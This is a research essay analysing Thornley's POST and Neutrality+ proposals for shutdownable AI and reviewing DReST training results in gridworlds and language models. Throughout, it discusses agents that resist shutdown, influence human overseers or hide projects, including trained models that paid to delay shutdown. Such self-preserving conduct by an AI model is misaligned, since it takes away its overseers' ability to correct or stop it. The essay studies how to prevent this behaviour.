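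Thornley says that Neutrality+ will count against advance commitments like this one, or the robot in his example, if they are costly enough. Here it improves on timestep dominance, because a cost charged at every length counts against the commitment each time. With equal weights, a charge of more than 2.4 at each length deters the agent from making the side bet, compared with 4.8 under timestep dominance. The robot becomes unattractive at about 42 cents instead of 83 (own working). At ten cents the agent must build it, since it expects an average of about $2.57 with the robot and $2.25 without. Thornley's other replies, that such commitments would usually be open or fairly benign, don't depend on which rule the agent follows.

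The same change affects his case in which surviving after resistance is evidence of the agent's power. Timestep dominance leaves the agent free to resist. With equal weights, however, resisting averages (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5 and allowing shutdown averages (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, so Neutrality+ requires the agent to resist (own working). In Greenblatt's hidden project case, hiding averages 6.4 and working openly averages 3. The agent has no preference for a long life in either case. It accepts a small loss at one length for a large gain at another, as it would with any good investment.

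### What is left of the gaps

If POST-agents choose at random between different lengths, they might also choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that choosing between these actions isn't choosing between lengths, because each action only changes how likely each length is. Allowing shutdown might make an early end 99% likely and resisting might make it 1% likely, but an early end and a later one remain possible either way. He argues that all of a competent agent's options will leave every length possible, since an agent that ruled out some length might accept a bet that loses a farm if that length occurs and gains nothing otherwise.

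Neutrality+ therefore ranks nearly all the options such an agent will face. Thornley notes that the agent's preferences are incomplete over all lotteries but complete over those that share the same lengths. He says the preference gaps play a "vital but indirect role". Developers create them in training by giving the agent choices between trajectories of different lengths, and the gaps later lead the agent to ignore the chance of each length.

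A small change in probability can eliminate a preference gap (own working). If an agent must choose between a certain noon run worth 5 and a certain midnight run worth 21, POST leaves it without a preference. Suppose instead that the first option yields the noon run worth 5 with probability 0.999 and otherwise a midnight run worth 20, while the second yields the midnight run worth 21 with probability 0.999 and otherwise the noon run worth 5. With equal weights on the two lengths, the averages are 12.5 and 13, so the agent always takes the second option and almost always runs until midnight. If the two midnight values are swapped, it always takes the first option and almost always stops at noon, for an improvement it gets only once in a thousand runs. If both midnight runs are worth 20, it is indifferent, and adding one cent to either option at either length makes it choose that option.

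So the agent does have complete preferences in deployment, but unlike the preferences that caused trouble in Thornley's simple theorem, they don't rank short runs against long ones. Suppose someone adds a fixed bonus *g* to the value of every late run (own working). For an expected utility maximiser, this adds 0.1*g* to the value of Leave and 0.9*g* to the value of the original Block, which strengthens its reason to block the button. For a neutral+ agent, the sums become 1 + 3 + *g* for Leave and 0 + 2 + *g* for Block, so the bonus cancels. However large the bonus is, the agent won't accept worse runs merely to make late runs more likely. It uses the weights to compare gains at one length with gains at another, never whole runs of different lengths. The danger comes from options that also change how good each run is.

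This kind of completeness also leaves fewer preference gaps for trammelling to fill. In the earlier example, the first schedule is worth 5 given noon and 19 given midnight, the second 3 and 20, and the third 4 and 18. A TD-agent might swap the first for the second and would then have to refuse the third, which fills the gap between the second and third. With equal weights the averages are 12, 11.5 and 11, so a neutral+ agent never makes the first swap (own working). When an agent already ranks two options, there is no gap between them for a series of offers to fill, although the agent is still vulnerable to money pumps that exploit its violations of Independence.

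Checking that the gaps between trajectories are still there is harder, because they show directly only when lengths are certain. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes what POST implies in these deterministic environments: the agent first picks a length at random and then reliably takes the best trajectory of that length. A deployed agent's ordinary choices involve uncertain lengths, so developers would have to test for the gaps indirectly, by offering the agent options that make one length more likely but leave it slightly worse off at every length. A neutral+ agent should refuse all of these options, whichever length they favour.

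## Random choice between lengths and what trained agents show

Developers can observe how often an agent picks each trajectory length, but they can't observe a preference gap directly. Thornley and his co-authors train agents to pick lengths at random and treat the random choices as evidence of such gaps.

### Why random choice counts as a gap

Thornley defines a lack of preference behaviourally, as choosing at random between two runs. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defends this definition by comparing agents with people. If someone picks A over B seven times in ten, we naturally suppose she has no preference. If she preferred A, she would be deliberately taking the option she likes less three times in ten. On Wentworth and Lorell's reading, an agent without a preference keeps what it already has. The paper rejects this reading, partly because many choices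 have no status quo.

Random choice could also be a sign of indifference, so developers need a third option to identify a gap. In an example from *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, an agent prefers a long run that collects 2 to one that collects 1, but chooses at random between either of them and a short run, so it must have a gap.

The proposal also depends on the claim behind Thornley's ice cream example, that an agent won't give anything up to influence a choice it is happy to leave to chance. For example, a customer who is happy with either of two identical coffees won't pay extra for the one on the left.

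Identical coffees are a case of indifference, though, and a noon run and a midnight run may differ a great deal. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* offers a more general argument. Imagine someone who is free to choose either of two options but decides by flipping a coin, and then pays to bias the coin toward one of them. She could have chosen that option for free. According to the paper, training should remove this kind of waste from capable agents. The argument also applies if the coin is already biased, because paying to change its bias is just as wasteful.

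The argument is persuasive for an agent that treats the two choices as related. But a trained agent might learn to pick at random when a prompt offers two fixed lengths and to maximise its expected score when a prompt mentions probabilities. Whether an agent that picks at random between lengths will also refuse to give up score to change the odds of each length is therefore partly an empirical question.

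### Agents that randomise for other reasons

Some agents choose at random even though they care about the result. For example, an agent using Thompson sampling, a method for choosing while still learning, assigns a probability to each hypothesis about how good its options are. It draws one hypothesis according to these probabilities and takes the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

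Suppose that a noon run is sure to be worth 5, and that a midnight run is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise (own working). The midnight run has the higher expected value, 6, but a Thompson sampler picks it only 60% of the time, which looks like a lack of preference. This mixture has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6. Once there is nothing left to learn, an agent that wants a high expected value should give up as much as 0.4 to guarantee that it picks midnight.

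An agent might also prefer the midnight run but sometimes choose otherwise by mistake. If it chooses the midnight run nine times in ten, it still counts as lacking a preference under the behavioural definition.

Developers can partly tell these cases apart. A Thompson sampler that already knows what each action leads to has no uncertainty to sample from, so it will choose reliably. This is a good reason to train and test POST in deterministic environments. To detect a noisy preference, developers can make one run better and see whether the agent picks it more often.

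An agent might also have learned to keep the lengths equally likely, because its training rewarded that. It would choose at random between two fixed lengths, but it might give up resources to lower the chance of a noon shutdown from 90% to 50%.

### How the DReST reward works

DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, is the reward function that Thornley and his co-authors use to produce random choice. The agent goes through the same situation many times. They call each run a mini-episode and the whole series a meta-episode. In mini-episode *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns:

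λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length.

Dividing by *m* gives the best short run and the best long run the same basic reward of 1, even if the long run collects more coins. The exponent is *N* minus (*i* − 1)/*k*, the number of times the agent would have chosen this length if it had spread its choices evenly. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has just made two long runs in a row (own working). Another long run earns at most 0.9, while a short run earns up to 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

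Over a series of 64 mini-episodes, this gives the agent a strong incentive to vary the length of its runs. An agent that always makes the best long run earns about 18.8 in total, while one that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best short run and the best long run earns about 66.9 on average (own working).

An agent that could remember its earlier choices would do even better without randomising. It could make 32 long runs and then 32 short ones, for a total of about 101.6 (own working). Developers therefore have to prevent the agent from telling mini-episodes apart, so that it must use the same probabilities in each one.

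*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* presents a theorem that, in any series of more than one mini-episode, the best policy splits its choices evenly and collects everything available at each length. The theorem is slightly too general (own working). With 64 mini-episodes and λ at 0.9, an agent that picks one of two lengths 30% of the time earns about 67.6, compared with 66.9 for an even split, because a neglected length gives very high rewards late in the series. The difference is only about 1%, and the agents trained in the paper with these settings still ended up close to an even split.

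### Tossing a coin at every step

Random choice doesn't by itself prevent trammelling. The agent that tossed a coin at ten and again at eleven would have to give up the second toss to avoid ending with the worse noon run. So a rule that prevents that outcome also removes some of the randomness that was supposed to show a preference gap.

DReST can teach either behaviour, depending on where a mini-episode begins (own working). If both offers fall within one mini-episode, the best available noon run is worth 5, so the one worth 4 earns a basic reward of 4/5 = 0.8. The agent learns to toss a coin at ten and to refuse the worse noon run at eleven. But if a new mini-episode begins at eleven, the noon run worth 4 is the best one available and earns 4/4 = 1, so the agent learns to toss a coin between that run and the midnight run.

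An agent could also randomly choose how long it will run at the start of an episode and then protect that choice against interference. This is a practical version of the objection that planning only moves trammelling to time zero. DReST's reward depends on the length that results, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid committing early.

Developers have two ways to respond, and Thornley's joint work already uses or proposes a version of each. The first is to inspect the probabilities of the agent's possible outputs at each step. The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses the probability that a language model gives to each option instead of sampling answers. This should work quite well against an early draw. A language model's randomness normally enters when it samples a word, so if it writes in its reasoning that it will run until midnight, its later probabilities will be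 lopsided. If the model instead bases its choice on an irrelevant detail of the prompt, its probabilities will be lopsided for each prompt even though its choices balance out across prompts.

Developers can also train directly towards equal probabilities. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists alternatives to DReST, such as penalising an agent for departing from a random reference policy or rewarding a weighted sum of neutrality and usefulness.

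However, if the agent had to choose with equal probabilities at every step, it would again lose out by tossing a coin at eleven. Developers could make an exception when the noon run on offer is worse than one the agent gave up earlier. But an operator who brings a shutdown forward at eleven will often leave the agent with such a run, because it has already spent time preparing for midnight (own working). The exception that protects the agent from bad trades would therefore also let it keep the midnight run. When lengths are uncertain, Neutrality+ can settle the choice in another way, but then the protection no longer comes from random choice.

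### Agents in gridworlds

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* reported the first DReST experiments in 2024 and was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The agents move around a small grid and collect coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent enters the cell with a button that delays shutdown.

The paper introduces two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*), where P(*l*) is the probability of length *l*. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the fraction of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

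The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents with an ordinary reward for collecting coins. Each agent learned by REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, over 131,072 mini-episodes. In the main gridworld, average neutrality was 0.99 for the DReST agents and 0.20 for the default agents. Usefulness was 0.90 for the DReST agents and 0.94 for the default agents. The researchers also trained agents in eight other gridworlds to check that the effect didn't depend on one layout. However, they trained separate agents for each gridworld, so the comparisons that would reveal a preference gap were between different agents.

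They also tested unequal rewards by no longer dividing by *m*. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the other a coin worth from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. The researchers conclude that developers need to equalise rewards only roughly, and that lowering λ would widen the acceptable range.

A neutrality of 0.5 is quite lopsided, though, because it means choosing one length about 89% of the time (own working). The agents also leaned towards the length with the better coin, as an agent with a noisy preference would. According to the coin-flip argument, even a strong lean is harmless if the agent would never give anything up to increase it. The agents had no chance to make that trade in this experiment.

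Cullen and colleagues moved to neural networks, training agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They generated 976 training gridworlds by rotating, reflecting and shifting 34 basic layouts, and tested the agents on different layouts. Each figure below is an average over five training runs of 100 million steps.

| Agent | Usefulness in training | Usefulness on new gridworlds | Neutrality on new gridworlds |
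|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the default agents on new gridworlds. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

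Neutrality also carried over, but less completely. An agent with a neutrality of 0.75 in every gridworld would choose one length about 79% of the time (own calculation). The average could also include gridworlds where the agent nearly always chose the same length.

Agents trained on more varied layouts were much more neutral in new gridworlds. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on only the 34 basic layouts had a neutrality of 0.524 on new gridworlds, compared with 0.805 for agents trained on all 976. For A2C, the figures were 0.440 and 0.750. So an agent can learn to be neutral in familiar situations but still be much less neutral in new ones.

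### Language models that can pay for a later shutdown

In the first version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of gridworlds. On 1,000 test prompts with coin values outside the training range, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, so it never chose a worse run of either length. A model fine-tuned with the default reward chose the best long run every time.

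They then gave the models a chance to influence a human overseer. In their example, a model that leaves the overseer alone has a 90% chance of being shut down early with 21 coins and a 10% chance of being shut down late with 46. Influencing the overseer reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the model then gets only 8 coins if it stops early and 30 if late. The expected number of coins rises from 23.5 to 24.5 (own working), although the model gets fewer coins at either length. The default model influenced the overseer in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%.

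This is a clear improvement, but 47% is close to the 50% expected from random answers. The model may have learned to answer at random whenever a question concerned its shutdown time, without learning to avoid influencing that time when doing so requires a sacrifice.

The revised paper contains a better test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts about ordinary tasks, such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. They tested the models on 500 similar prompts about new kinds of tasks. In another 500 test prompts, the model could accept a lower score at each length to make a later shutdown more likely.

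In one of these prompts, the task is to write a speech for a mayor. If the model does nothing, it has a 60% chance of stopping early and scoring 4, and a 40% chance of stopping late and scoring 9. It can reduce the chance of an early stop to 30%, but its speech will then score 3 if it stops early or 8 if it stops late. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 (own working), but lowers the score by 1 point whether the model stops early or late. This is the same kind of choice as between Leave and Block. The table shows the average results.

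| Model | Chance of choosing a long run | Neutrality | Chance of paying for a later shutdown | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.995 | 0.009 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.487 | 0.998 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.789 | 0.709 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.502 | 0.999 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

These results are the best available evidence for the claim about payment. The lengths in the training prompts were always certain, but the models also became less likely to pay when lengths were uncertain. Qwen's chance of paying fell from above 50% to well below it, and Llama's started below 50% and fell further. If DReST had only made their answers more random, both chances would have moved towards 50%.

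The models still don't refuse reliably. If a developer samples Qwen's answers and it has a 29.7% chance of paying each time, the probability that it pays at least once in ten independent opportunities is 1 − 0.703¹⁰, or about 97% (own working). Thornley's theory requires the model to prefer not paying, but on his behavioural definition, a model that sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't has no preference between the two.

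Developers could make the model always give its most likely answer, which would nearly eliminate the payments. But the model would then stop choosing at random between lengths. If it gave the short run a probability of 0.51 and the long run 0.49 on some prompt, it would always choose the short run on that prompt.

The revised experiment compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, not with one fine-tuned on the same prompts under an ordinary reward, so some of the change might come from practice with this kind of question rather than from DReST.

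Three sets of 200 control prompts help show what the models learned. The DReST version of Qwen favoured influencing the shutdown when this improved the score at each length. It was close to indifferent when influence carried no penalty, and weakly avoided influence when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. This roughly matches what the theory predicts, including the drawback that an agent will influence its shutdown when doing so raises its score. Llama was reluctant to influence its shutdown even when this improved the score at each length. This looks more like a learned aversion to interfering with shutdown than like neutrality about length, though operators might welcome it.

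### What the training costs

Thornley and his co-authors report that the "shutdownability tax" of DReST is small, because their first agents learned to be useful about as quickly as default agents. Thorstad claims that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a "high safety tax" on performance. These claims are compatible because the first is about how quickly agents learn and the second is about how well they perform once trained.

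The usefulness measure doesn't count the kind of loss that concerns Thorstad. In one gridworld from the 2026 paper, the best short run collects 2 and the best long run collects 4. A perfect DReST agent collects 3 on average and has a usefulness of 1, while an agent that always delays its shutdown collects 4 (own working). The loss can be larger when there are more lengths. If only the longest of ten lengths leaves enough time to finish a task, an agent that chooses each length equally often will finish it one time in ten.

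Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that maximised the number of coins would have to prefer longer runs in many gridworlds. They also don't expect deployed agents to waste opportunities in this way, because agents that follow Neutrality+ wouldn't choose randomly between most of their options. They plan to measure how well such agents perform overall. Until then, Thorstad's charge is convincing for choices between fixed lengths but unproven for deployment.

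Thorstad also questions whether the loss of performance is justified. He points out that most of the persistent resistance in the maths experiment by Schlatter and colleagues came from one model, Grok 4, and that the experiment didn't involve serious harm. If training agents to respect shutdown requests usually works, developers have less reason to accept a large loss of performance. But the DReST results provide little evidence for either side, because nobody has yet compared DReST with simpler training against shutdown resistance.

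### Choices the agents never faced

None of these experiments offered an agent a sequence of trades. The gridworld agents took several steps, but each gridworld had only one delay button, which disappeared after the agent pressed it. The language models answered a single question. So no agent could trade a good noon run for a midnight run and then decide whether to trade that for a worse noon run.

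The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about trammelling. Developers could test for it by putting both offers in one conversation, reading the model's probabilities at the second choice, and then presenting the second choice alone (own working). If the model always refuses the worse noon run in the full conversation but chooses at random when it sees only the second offer, the earlier offer has changed its behaviour. They could also test whether the model will accept a lower score to keep the midnight run.

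The experiments also don't cover side bets. In the main payment test, influencing the shutdown lowers the score at every length, so timestep dominance rules it out. Neutrality+ can require a model to accept a side bet that a model trained only not to influence its shutdown would refuse.

No experiment tested precommitment either. No operator tried to change the shutdown time after the agent had settled on a length, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would resist changes to a length it had randomly chosen early on.

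The language models did get chances to change length by giving something up, but in these tests the influence always made a later shutdown more likely. POST should make an agent equally unwilling to give something up for an earlier shutdown. Offers in both directions would also help to identify a model that wants to keep the lengths balanced. In the speech example, accepting the offer changes the chances from 60:40 to 30:70, which makes them less even, so such a model would refuse for the wrong reason (own working). It might accept the offer to influence the overseer, which makes the chances more even by changing them from 90:10 to 25:75.
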